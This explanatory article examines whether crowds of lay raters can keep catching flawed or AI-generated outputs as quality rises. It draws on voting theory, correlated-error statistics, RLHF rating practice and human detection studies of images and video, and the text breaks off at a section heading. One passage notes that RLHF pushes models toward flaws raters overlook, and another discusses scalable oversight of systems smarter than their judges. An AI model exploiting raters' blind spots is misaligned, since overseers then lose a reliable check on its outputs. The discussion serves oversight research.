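# Can crowds of non-experts keep catching flawed AI outputs as quality rises?

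## What counts as a crowd catching a flawed output?

Crowd evaluation means asking many people to judge the same item and combining their answers into one verdict. AI companies use it to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and researchers use it to measure how convincing machine-made text, images and video have become. The judges usually have no training in the subject. As AI systems improve, their errors and forgeries may become harder for these judges to notice, and adding more judges may or may not compensate.

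*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) provides a fairly ordinary example. On 20 October 2025, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and showed each of them four short videos. They paid each participant £1.50 for the set, which they expected to take ten minutes. Participants labelled a video "authentic" if neither the sound nor the picture seemed altered, and "manipulated" if at least one did. Ten people judged each video, and the researchers gave it the label with more votes, or "authentic" if the vote was tied.

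Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used nearly the same procedure for sentences in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People from the same website checked single sentences from the replies of Gemini, Google's chatbot, and could search the web before answering. The paper's representative example comes from an answer about why some lakes turn green: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The elements are phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence is accurate. A tied vote counted as "Inaccurate", the opposite of the video rule. The tie rule determines whether researchers risk missing a flawed output or flagging a sound one when raters split evenly.

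The people in both studies were lay raters, meaning people who judge outputs without professional knowledge of the subject or of detection. A crowd is many lay raters whose judgments of the same items are combined. The raters need not meet or talk. The simplest way to combine their judgments is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its raters chose.

### Misses, false alarms and the trouble with accuracy

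Suppose ten lay raters check 100 chatbot sentences, of which 80 are correct and 20 contain an error. The counts are invented.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Raters (of ten) who judge each one correctly | Result of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and looks it | 76 | 8 | passes, rightly |
| Correct but surprising | 4 | 4 | flagged: a false alarm |
| Plainly wrong | 8 | 9 | flagged, rightly |
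| Wrong but plausible | 12 | 3 | passes: a miss |

The third column gives item accuracy, the share of raters who judge an item correctly. It is 90% for a plain error and 30% for a plausible one. The miss rate is the share of flawed items that the crowd judges good, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that the crowd flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%.

This crowd's overall accuracy is 84%, but a crowd that approved every sentence without reading it would score 80%. If 80 of the 100 sentences were wrong instead of 20, accuracy would drop to 51%, even though the same people made mistakes at the same rates.

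In the table, voting also raised the share of flawed sentences missed, from 46% for individual raters to 60% for the majority, but it cut false alarms from 22% to 5%. A vote amplifies whatever most raters already think about an item, and most of them are wrong about the plausible errors.

The video study shows the same pattern with real people. Soprano and colleagues took 12 authentic clips and 36 manipulated ones from each of two existing collections of deepfakes, videos in which software has altered the picture, the voice or both. In the harder set, individual raters flagged authentic clips as manipulated 22.5% of the time and passed manipulated clips as authentic 54.7% of the time. Majority voting lowered the false alarm rate to 8% (1 clip in 12) but raised the miss rate to 72% (26 clips in 36). In the easier set, the miss rate rose from 37% to 44%.

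Overall accuracy on the harder set was 44%, worse than tossing a coin, largely because three in four clips were fakes. With the same error rates, this crowd would have scored about 76% on a set of 36 authentic clips and 12 fakes. With one fake in a hundred, it would have scored about 91%, while calling every clip authentic would have scored 99%. Accuracy therefore means little without the proportion of flawed items, and the separate error rates for authentic and flawed items are more useful.

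Neither rate can be calculated without knowing the right answers. This was easy for the deepfakes, because the people who built the collections knew which clips they had altered. For the Gemini sentences, three raters with training in fact-checking judged each one, and their majority verdict became the trusted label. The crowd was therefore compared with a smaller, better-trained group. Jain and colleagues checked some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate, but labels made this way could be wrong on harder material.

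### Made by a machine, or wrong?

The video raters did origin detection, which is judging whether a person or a machine made an item, or whether a machine altered a recording. The sentence raters did error detection, which is judging whether an item is false, faulty or harmful, whoever made it. The sentence raters all knew already that a machine, Gemini, had written the sentences they checked.

Many experiments ask only whether something is "real" or "fake", which conflates recognizing AI output with catching a flaw in it. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that a machine's paraphrase of a true news story is not misinformation, yet a real-or-fake test counts it as such. Similarly, a medicine leaflet might be obviously written by a chatbot and still give every dose correctly. Recognizing the style doesn't help a reader judge the doses, and a reader who misses the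 style may still catch a wrong dose. Deepfakes are a special case because the alteration is usually what misleads, so finding it comes close to finding the flaw.

An early experiment that asked both questions found that people judged truth much better than origin. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, showed 697 people a selection from 220 tweets, some by Twitter users and some by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Respondents identified the origin correctly about 50% of the time on average, no better than chance. They recognised 63% of the human tweets as human but only 37% of the machine tweets as machine-made, so they answered "human" most of the time for both kinds. When judging truth, they were right about 78% of the accurate tweets and 91% of the false ones.

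That result should be discounted somewhat because the tweets dealt with vaccines, the flat Earth, 5G and other familiar controversies, and many respondents probably already knew the answers. Spotting errors this way relies on what a person already believes, so it may not work as well on an unfamiliar subject.

The gap is narrower with newer models. In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 504 people rate news fragments on separate scales for origin and truth, using text from seven models up to GPT-4o. Participants were right about origin 58% of the time and about fake content 68% of the time. For truthful machine-written text, they were right about origin 45% of the time and about truth 66% of the time. Fatigue also seemed to affect the two abilities differently. Accuracy on fake news fell from 71% over the first ten items to 61% over the third ten, while accuracy on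 origin stayed near 56%. The researchers call that trend exploratory because they did not adjust for participants dropping out. Still, the pattern would be strange if both judgments relied on the same skill.

This means that the large literature on whether people can detect AI origin cannot tell us whether they can detect errors, though lay raters' 68% is still far from good. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies and found that human accuracy on origin mostly clustered around chance. Ramos also asked whether the ability to tell should matter for how people evaluate content. It mostly should not matter to someone checking a chatbot's work, but it plainly matters to someone deciding whether a politician really said the words in a clip.

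Accuracy can also mislead when nearly all the samples are of one kind. In *Can Humans Tell?*, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so a participant who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time. Loth and colleagues instead compared the average ratings of human and machine text, and found no significant difference. But only about 2% of their 2,318 judgments, fewer than fifty, were of human-written text, so this is weak evidence that people cannot tell the two apart.

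### Where lay judgments enter AI development

The most consequential use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters approve of. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would pick. They then train the first model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore doesn't penalize a flaw that raters regularly overlook, and if the flawed reply reads better, training pushes the model towards it.

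The choices come from different kinds of raters. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that the raters are typically crowdsourced workers, and that ChatGPT sometimes asks its own users to choose between two replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that some public preference datasets used a language model instead of human raters. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and some of those professionals would not count as lay raters.

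Crowd work continues, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for crowd workers: choosing between replies, evaluating safety, and trying to provoke bad behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people generated the 133 million chats on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026.

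*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A DeepMind team the same year asked its raters about violations of particular rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. A rater can miss a violation of a rule. When raters are asked only which reply seems better, it is much less clear what counts as a miss, unless somebody checks afterwards whether the favoured reply contained a mistake. Developers can measure how often raters agree, but agreement doesn't show that they caught an error, because they may all have overlooked it.

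Public leaderboards use the same kind of choice. LMArena, a website that ranks language models, shows visitors two anonymous answers side by side and lets anyone vote for the better one. Factuality ratings like those of the Gemini sentences are closer to error detection. Soprano and colleagues see crowds as a possible first screen in content moderation, where platforms face pressure to find and label synthetic media quickly. This would be a use of origin detection.

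### Supervising a system that knows more than its judges

All of these uses assume that raters can recognise a bad output. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for instance by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of outputs. The distinction matters for crowds because hiring more lay raters allows more outputs to be checked, but whether it helps with outputs that are harder to judge is an open question.

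Researchers cannot easily test such methods on systems that outperform everyone, because nobody could grade the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge how well the non-experts did only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical book.

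The first trial was small and used questions with known answers in place of experts. Five people per task answered 100 hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each task who had outscored the model without help, since that person was no longer the weaker judge. The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

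Current schemes are mostly designed for a single judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that they break a hard task into pieces on the assumption that one human can judge each piece clearly and correctly, when even experts will disagree on some pieces. An obvious fix is to have many people judge each piece, but this works only if they don't all misjudge the same pieces.

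### What it means for quality to rise

An AI system's outputs can improve because they contain fewer flaws, because the remaining flaws are less visible, or both. In origin detection, where the crowd judges whether an output came from an AI, only visibility can change, because every AI output counts as flawed however good it is. Improvement therefore shows up only in the miss rate, the share of AI outputs that the crowd fails to identify.

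Both the number of flawed answers and the share a crowd misses change from one model to the next, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose an older model gives 100 flawed answers in every thousand and a crowd misses 30% of them. The crowd catches 70 and lets 30 through. The next model gives only 50 flawed answers per thousand, but they are subtler, and the crowd misses 80%. Now it catches 10 and lets 40 through. The model has improved, but more flawed answers reach the people who rely on the crowd's approval. A developer who watched only the crowd's flags would see them fall from 70 to 10 and conclude that errors had dropped by a factor of seven, when they had dropped by half.

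A more capable model does not always make fewer errors of every kind. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 outperforms its predecessor, Mythos 5, on most of the company's capability tests. But on factual questions it had to answer from memory, the newer model declined to answer less often and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

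## When does adding judges help, and when does it make things worse?

The case for asking many people rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, published in 1785. Suppose n people answer the same yes-or-no question, with n odd so that they cannot tie. Each has the same probability p of being right, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's mistake more likely. Then the probability that most of them are right is

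P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of people who answer correctly and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 for each of the three possible pairs, or 0.432 altogether. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly better than one judge. Eleven judges reach about 75%, and 101 judges about 98%.

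If p, each judge's chance of being right, is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would produce a wrong majority less than once in a billion votes. They take this as a sign that the premises are wrong, since real electorates are clearly fallible.

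Under the same formula, adding judges can also make the majority less accurate. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct about 25% of the time with 11 judges and about 2% of the time with 101. In a large group the share of correct votes settles close to p, so adding judges helps only when p is above one half.

The judges don't all need the same skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that a very large crowd still gets the right answer if its members' average chance of being right is above one half, although adding another person doesn't always improve the result. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an example with three jurors who are right 70% of the time on average. If two are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, the majority is always right, compared with about 78% of the time when each juror is right 70%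 of the time.

For a crowd that checks AI outputs, p is the item accuracy. If 60% of lay raters would flag a flawed sentence, taking a vote helps catch it. If only 40% would flag it, a single rater is more likely to catch it than a crowd is.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

A headline accuracy figure is an average over items, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to such averages. The table compares two sets of items on which judges are right 60% of the time on average. In the first set, accuracy is 60% on every item. In the second, it is 80% on half the items and 40% on the other half.

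| Independent judges | Correct majorities, all items at 0.6 | Correct majorities, half at 0.8 and half at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 51% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

On the mixed set, 11 judges get 99% of the easier items right but only 25% of the harder ones, for an average of 62%. Adding more judges barely improves accuracy on the easier items and keeps lowering it on the harder ones. Accuracy on the whole set peaks at five judges, and with 17 or more it is lower than a single judge's. *When the crowd gets it wrong* reports a similar peak in simulations where some judges depend on others, with certain small groups beating an unlimited crowd.

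A large crowd can fail on items that are only slightly too hard for its members. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine judges who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with equal numbers of each. The average judge is right 74% of the time, but the majority vote of a huge crowd is right only about half the time, because it gets almost all the difficult problems wrong. They prove that as a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which judges are right more than half the time, plus half the share on which they are right exactly half the time.

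They also give a condition under which adding judges does not hurt. There must be at least as many items at 0.6 as at 0.4, at least as many at 0.7 as at 0.3, and so on for every pair of values equally far from one half. The mixed set breaks this condition, since half its items are at 0.4 and none are at 0.6. Dietrich and Spiekermann find the condition plausible for competent people facing the usual range of problems in their field. It seems less likely to hold for the flaws in a polished AI system, because developers can most easily remove the flaws that people notice, and those that remain are probably weighted towards ones that people miss.

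When a crowd decides by majority vote, a small improvement in the generator can produce a large drop in what the crowd catches. Suppose 55% of raters would notice a certain kind of fake, and the next version of the generator improves it slightly, so that only 45% notice. One rater's chance of catching it falls by ten percentage points, and a researcher who tracked only the average rater would see that gentle decline. With 11 independent raters, however, the chance of a correct majority falls from 63% to 37%, and with 101 raters it falls from 84% to 16%.

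For some fakes, individual accuracy is already well below 50%. Hegeman and Trueblood, in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, cite an earlier experiment in which people judged AI-made White faces correctly only 31.5% of the time. If accuracy were the same for every one of those faces, a majority of 11 independent raters would be correct about 10% of the time.

Adding judges also helps little on very easy items, because individuals already get them right. By the formula, 11 judges add about 22 points of accuracy on an item that individuals get right 70% of the time, but only 10 points on one they get right 90% of the time. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* found roughly this pattern when people decided whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar person, with crowds gaining most on items that about 70% of individuals got right. In experiments on deepfakes,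 voting likewise improved accuracy on some items and reduced it on others.

### How shared errors shrink a crowd

Raters can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a government in late 2007 that asks each of its economic advisers separately whether a recession is coming. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking and shared conditions such as noise or heat among the causes of such shared errors. When raters judge an AI output, the misleading evidence is often the output itself, which they all see. They may also read the same search result or consult the same chatbot.

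A standard formula from survey statistics puts a number on the loss. Score each judge 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. One judge's score has variance p(1 − p), so the average score of n independent judges has variance p(1 − p)/n. Now let r be the correlation between any two judges' mistakes, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that the judges always fail together. Each pair of judges adds some shared variation, and the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. A smaller number of independent judges would have given the same variance, and that effective number is

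n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.1, 11 judges are worth 5.5 independent ones, 100 judges are worth 9.2, and 1,000 judges are worth 9.9. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which here is 10, no matter how many judges join.

The clearest recent measurements come from panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

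Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges that chose the better of two replies. The correlation among them was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. The researchers could not identify the cause. Counting every vote as separate evidence can also produce false confidence. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system was significantly better under a test that counted votes this way, but not under a test that accounted for the shared errors.

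The formula applies to people too, but the correlations may differ. Kohli estimates that ten human raters of the same sentences are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, a better ratio than the AI panel's. That estimate is probably too high, because the "correct" answer for each sentence was the majority label of 100 human raters, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

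Independence matters more as a crowd grows. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* explains why for numerical estimates. A very small group gains little from averaging in any case, but a large group gains a lot if its errors fall on both sides of the true value and very little if most fall on the same side.

Mixed difficulty and shared errors are closely related. In the set with items at 0.8 and 0.4, the judges err independently on each item. But if one judge gets an item wrong, it is probably one of the harder items, so the next judge is more likely to get it wrong too. Across the set, their errors therefore have a correlation of 1/6, and an unlimited crowd is equivalent to six independent judges.

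But six independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would do much better than the 50% that this unlimited crowd achieves. Even five would reach 68%. The effective number measures how much random variation the crowd averages away, not whether the remaining view is true. Hossain and colleagues give the same warning, and their results support it. The three leading models, worth 1.4 judges, reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a mixed panel of 11 models, worth 3.8, reached 91.5%.

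A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 configurations of AI judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge in it. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model matched or beat the panel. Pooling can also help human experts. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that combining radiologists' readings caught more disease and raised fewer false alarms. The gains levelled off at around nine radiologists. Shared errors could explain this, but even independent judges add less and less as a group grows.

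### What happens to the flags when flaws become rare

A crowd becomes harder to rely on as the system it checks improves, even if the crowd's error rates stay the same. Suppose a crowd catches 60% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows its results on 1,000 outputs from an older system, where 30% are flawed, and 1,000 from a newer one, where 2% are.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | 30% flawed | 2% flawed |
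|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 180 | 12 |
| Flawed and passed | 120 | 8 |
| Sound but flagged | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 11% |

The raters have not got any worse. There are simply many more sound outputs on which to raise a false alarm, and far fewer flaws to find. In general, the share of flags that are right is

c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b)),

where c is the catch rate, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, the share of outputs that are flawed.

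People who use only the outputs that pass are much better off with the newer system, because only eight flawed outputs per thousand reach them, compared with 120 before. Even if the remaining flaws were subtler and the crowd caught just 20% of them, only 16 would get through. The newer system would be worse for these people only if each remaining flaw did much more harm.

An expert who reviews the flags would find that about nine in ten are mistaken, and might reasonably stop taking them seriously. A developer who used the flags to decide what to correct in training would mostly be correcting sound outputs.

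One way to reduce false alarms is to send every flagged output to a second crowd with the same error rates. If the two crowds' mistakes were unrelated, the second would confirm about 7 of the 12 correct flags and about 10 of the 98 false ones, so around 42% of the remaining flags would be right. But it would also reject about 5 of the 12 correct flags. If both crowds found the same sound outputs suspicious, the second would remove far fewer of the false alarms.

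### What cleverer pooling can and cannot repair

Majority vote gives everyone equal weight, including people who click at random. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. In the paper's medical setting, several observers record the same facts about a patient, and some of them make mistakes. A similar procedure could be used for a crowd that checks AI outputs.

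1. Take a provisional answer for each item, for instance the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's judgments with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater misses flaws and how often they raise false alarms.
3. Recalculate how likely each item is to be flawed, giving more weight to the raters with better estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

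The weights can differ a great deal. A rater who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds on an item by a factor of nine, while one who is right 60% of the time shifts them by a factor of 1.5. Five of these weaker raters who agree shift the odds by a factor of about 7.6, so one good rater can outvote them. A rater who answers at random counts for almost nothing.

This method works well when raters differ in care or skill and the careless ones make scattered mistakes. Its key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that raters' judgments are independent given the true answer. As *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing* (2023) points out, it also assigns each rater a single pattern of errors for all tasks. A rater who is very good at catching plain errors but very bad at catching plausible ones therefore gets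 an average that fits neither kind.

Votes alone cannot show whether raters are right 80% of the time or 20% of the time, because the same votes fit both cases if every true answer is reversed. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) notes that researchers therefore usually add an assumption, for example that every rater, or the average rater, is right at least half the time. When most raters share a mistake, the weighting procedure can penalise the people who avoided it. If seven of ten raters pass the same 20 plausible errors and the other three flag them all, the provisional answers list those 20 items as sound. The three careful raters then each appear to have raised 20 false alarms, and they may lose weight in the next round.

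Kohli tried this on the nine AI judges, and it scored 70.7% on the main test, slightly worse than the 72.0% from a plain majority. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, gave 72.2%. Across four sets of items, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

Small sets of items cause a different problem. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that the original fitting method often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which would mean that a rater never errs on some kind of item. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) reduces the data required by using the order of rating scales, and shows that Dawid and Skene's model needs several times as many items for the same accuracy. But AGORA also assumes that judges' ratings are independent once the item's quality is fixed, so it does not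 remove shared errors.

A simpler change is to flag an output even when fewer than half the raters object. In *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show that Condorcet's theorem treats misses and false alarms as one kind of error. Separating the two shows that a large group of independent raters can reduce both if the share of votes needed for a flag lies between the individual false alarm rate and the individual catch rate.

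Suppose each rater flags 30% of plausible errors and 10% of sound outputs. Majority voting fails because its 50% threshold is not between those two rates, and 11 raters would catch only 8% of the errors. If three flags out of 11 were enough, the same raters would catch 69% of the errors and wrongly flag 9% of the sound outputs. With 101 raters and a threshold of 21 flags, they would catch about 98% of the errors, even though each rater misses most of them, and wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the sound outputs.

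Marshall and colleagues also explain why low thresholds suit rare events. When flaws are rare, or false alarms are costly, a sensible rater hesitates to flag anything, so fewer than half may flag even a real flaw. A majority rule then makes the group even more cautious than its members.

However, no threshold can separate flawed outputs from sound ones unless raters flag the flawed ones more often. Real outputs also vary more than those in the example, and a true but surprising statement may attract more flags than a smoothly written false one. The base rate also matters. With 20 flawed outputs in 1,000, the three-of-11 rule would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 88 sound ones. Choosing the threshold also requires knowing roughly how often raters flag each kind of output, which usually takes a set of items with known answers.

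*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to get something like a threshold from the raters themselves. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that proves more popular than people predicted.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "Yes" wins the vote but gets less support than people predicted, so the method picks "no". Weighting the votes by confidence would not have helped, because people who were wrong felt about as sure as those who were right.

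The same method could catch a plausible error in a chatbot's answer. Suppose 70% of raters pass the answer and predict that 90% of people will too. The other 30% spot the mistake, realise that it is easy to miss, and predict that 75% will pass the answer. The average prediction is about 86%, well above the actual 70%, so the method flags the answer.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split and the method had less chance to overturn the vote. The art results are especially relevant to rare flaws. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the professionals' majority did so only 10% of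 the time, because everyone knew that expensive works are rare and voted accordingly. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

Prelec and colleagues prove that, with ideal respondents, their method selects the best answer that the available evidence supports. So to catch a flawed output, it needs at least some raters who have evidence of the flaw, and people's predictions of others' answers must reflect how many are likely to miss it. A minority who merely guess "flawed" don't provide that evidence. None of the 490 questions involved AI outputs, and a lay crowd may include no one who can recognize a clever falsehood about an obscure subject.

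Hegeman and Trueblood tested whether crowds could tell AI-made faces from real ones if each person's judgments were corrected before averaging. They used 32 images with known answers, half of them real, to learn how each participant's judgments related to the truth, then corrected that person's judgments of other images. If someone tends to find AI faces more convincing than real ones, the correction can turn that bias into useful information. The plain average failed, giving more weight to accurate participants helped somewhat, and the correction succeeded. But the correction depends on people continuing to make the same mistakes. A new generator may fool them in a different way, and the correction would then need a new set of images with known answers.

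## How well can one person still spot machine-made content?

Voting helps lay raters only on items that most of them judge correctly, so it matters how far individuals are from 50%. The share of AI-generated images that people recognise has fallen towards that level. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that US adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 about 54% of the time.

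Whether a 54% catch rate is close to chance, as Das calls it, depends on how often people also flag genuine photographs. Someone who can't tell fakes from genuine photographs flags both at the same rate, which need not be 50%. If people flag half of all genuine photographs, catching 54% of fakes shows almost no ability. If they flag only a quarter, they are twice as likely to flag a fake as a genuine photograph, and they would be right about 65% of the time on an even mix. Many studies of origin detection compare the catch rate with 50%, which makes people look worse than they are.

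### Images

Microsoft ran one of the largest tests as an online game, the "Real or Not Quiz". In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players, who were right 62% of the time. They did best on human portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Players missed 55% of the images from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator, which was the highest error rate in the quiz, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). Roca and colleagues think an image's look depends on the model's training data, not on the type of model.

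People did considerably better in a bigger experiment. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 visitors to a public website in 2024. The main part of the experiment used 149 photographs and 450 images of people from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, excluding images that more than 90% of visitors got right. Among people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

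Kamali and colleagues conclude that complicated scenes are easier to judge because more can go wrong in them. Their averages support this only weakly. Visitors recognised 73% of AI portraits, 77% of full-body images and 76% of posed groups, but only 73% of candid groups, the most complex category. The difference is clearer in the hardest tenth of images, which included 16% of the portraits and 3% of the posed groups. Microsoft's players found portraits easiest, but the other images there were often landscapes, whereas all of Kamali's images contained people.

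Longer viewing helped more. The website randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen, so the differences in accuracy are good evidence that viewing time affected it. Visitors recognised 72% of AI images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds. One AI image fooled 73% of people who saw it for one second, but only 30% of those who saw it for twenty.

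Extra time helped most with what the researchers call functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Visitors may not have been looking for these. About 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy, such as strange hands, and only 21% mentioned functional flaws. Yet the researchers found functional flaws more often than anatomical ones in the difficult images.

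By December 2025, a smaller test had found that people did little better than guessing. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) fed captions from real photographs of men and women to Midjourney v7 and kept the most realistic results. The 165 users saw 20 images at a time from a set of 120, half showing women and half men. They were right 54% of the time, catching 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 44% of the photographs. Most heard about the test through the author's contacts and social media, and they probably knew more about AI than the average person.

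Pavão's users also did better when they took longer. But they chose their own pace, and careful people may have been both slower and more accurate, so Kamali's timed images are better evidence of whether extra time helps.

### Video

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on silent clips of everyday scenes. Each person watched nine real clips and nine made by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly identified 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones.

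In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found a similar average accuracy of 60% with 18 real and 18 AI clips. Their viewers did better on film and historical scenes than on nature footage, which they often took for AI. The method of generation also mattered. Xue and colleagues report that viewers in this experiment correctly identified only 43% of the clips generated from a text description alone.

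In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists caught 44.5% of fake clips and wrongly flagged 33% of real ones as fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used far more material, with three reviewers for each of 16,038 generated videos and 1,812 real ones. Reviewers caught 60% of the generated videos and wrongly flagged 23% of the real ones. Their catch rate varied by generator, from 76% for OmniWeaving to 41% for Seedance 2.0, whose videos they still flagged nearly twice as often as real ones.

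None of these experiments shows a change over time, because each used different clips and viewers. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because it mixed clips from three collections in the same session, so the same people judged all of them under the same conditions. Two earlier collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, contain mostly real footage in which software swapped, animated or lip-synced a face. The new collection, also called DF26, contains entire scenes of one person speaking, generated by seven recent models. Roughly 118 student volunteers completed 232 sessions, each with 15 real and 15 fake clips, all silent and five seconds long.

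The students caught 74.5% of the CelebDF++ fakes and 69.8% of the DeepSpeak fakes, but only 52.6% of those in the new DF26 collection. They recognised about three quarters of the real clips in every collection, so they missed more fakes in DF26 because they found less in them to suspect, not because they had become more trusting.

The students could still often tell real from fake, so the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, but the students flagged only 24% of the real DF26 clips. On an even mix of real and fake clips, they would be right about 64% of the time, a substantial drop from 75% for CelebDF++.

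The students could not spot clips from one generator, LTX 2.3, when it started from a frame of a real video. They flagged these clips 25% of the time, about as often as they flagged real footage, as would be expected if the clips contained no visible sign of their origin.

### Voices and text

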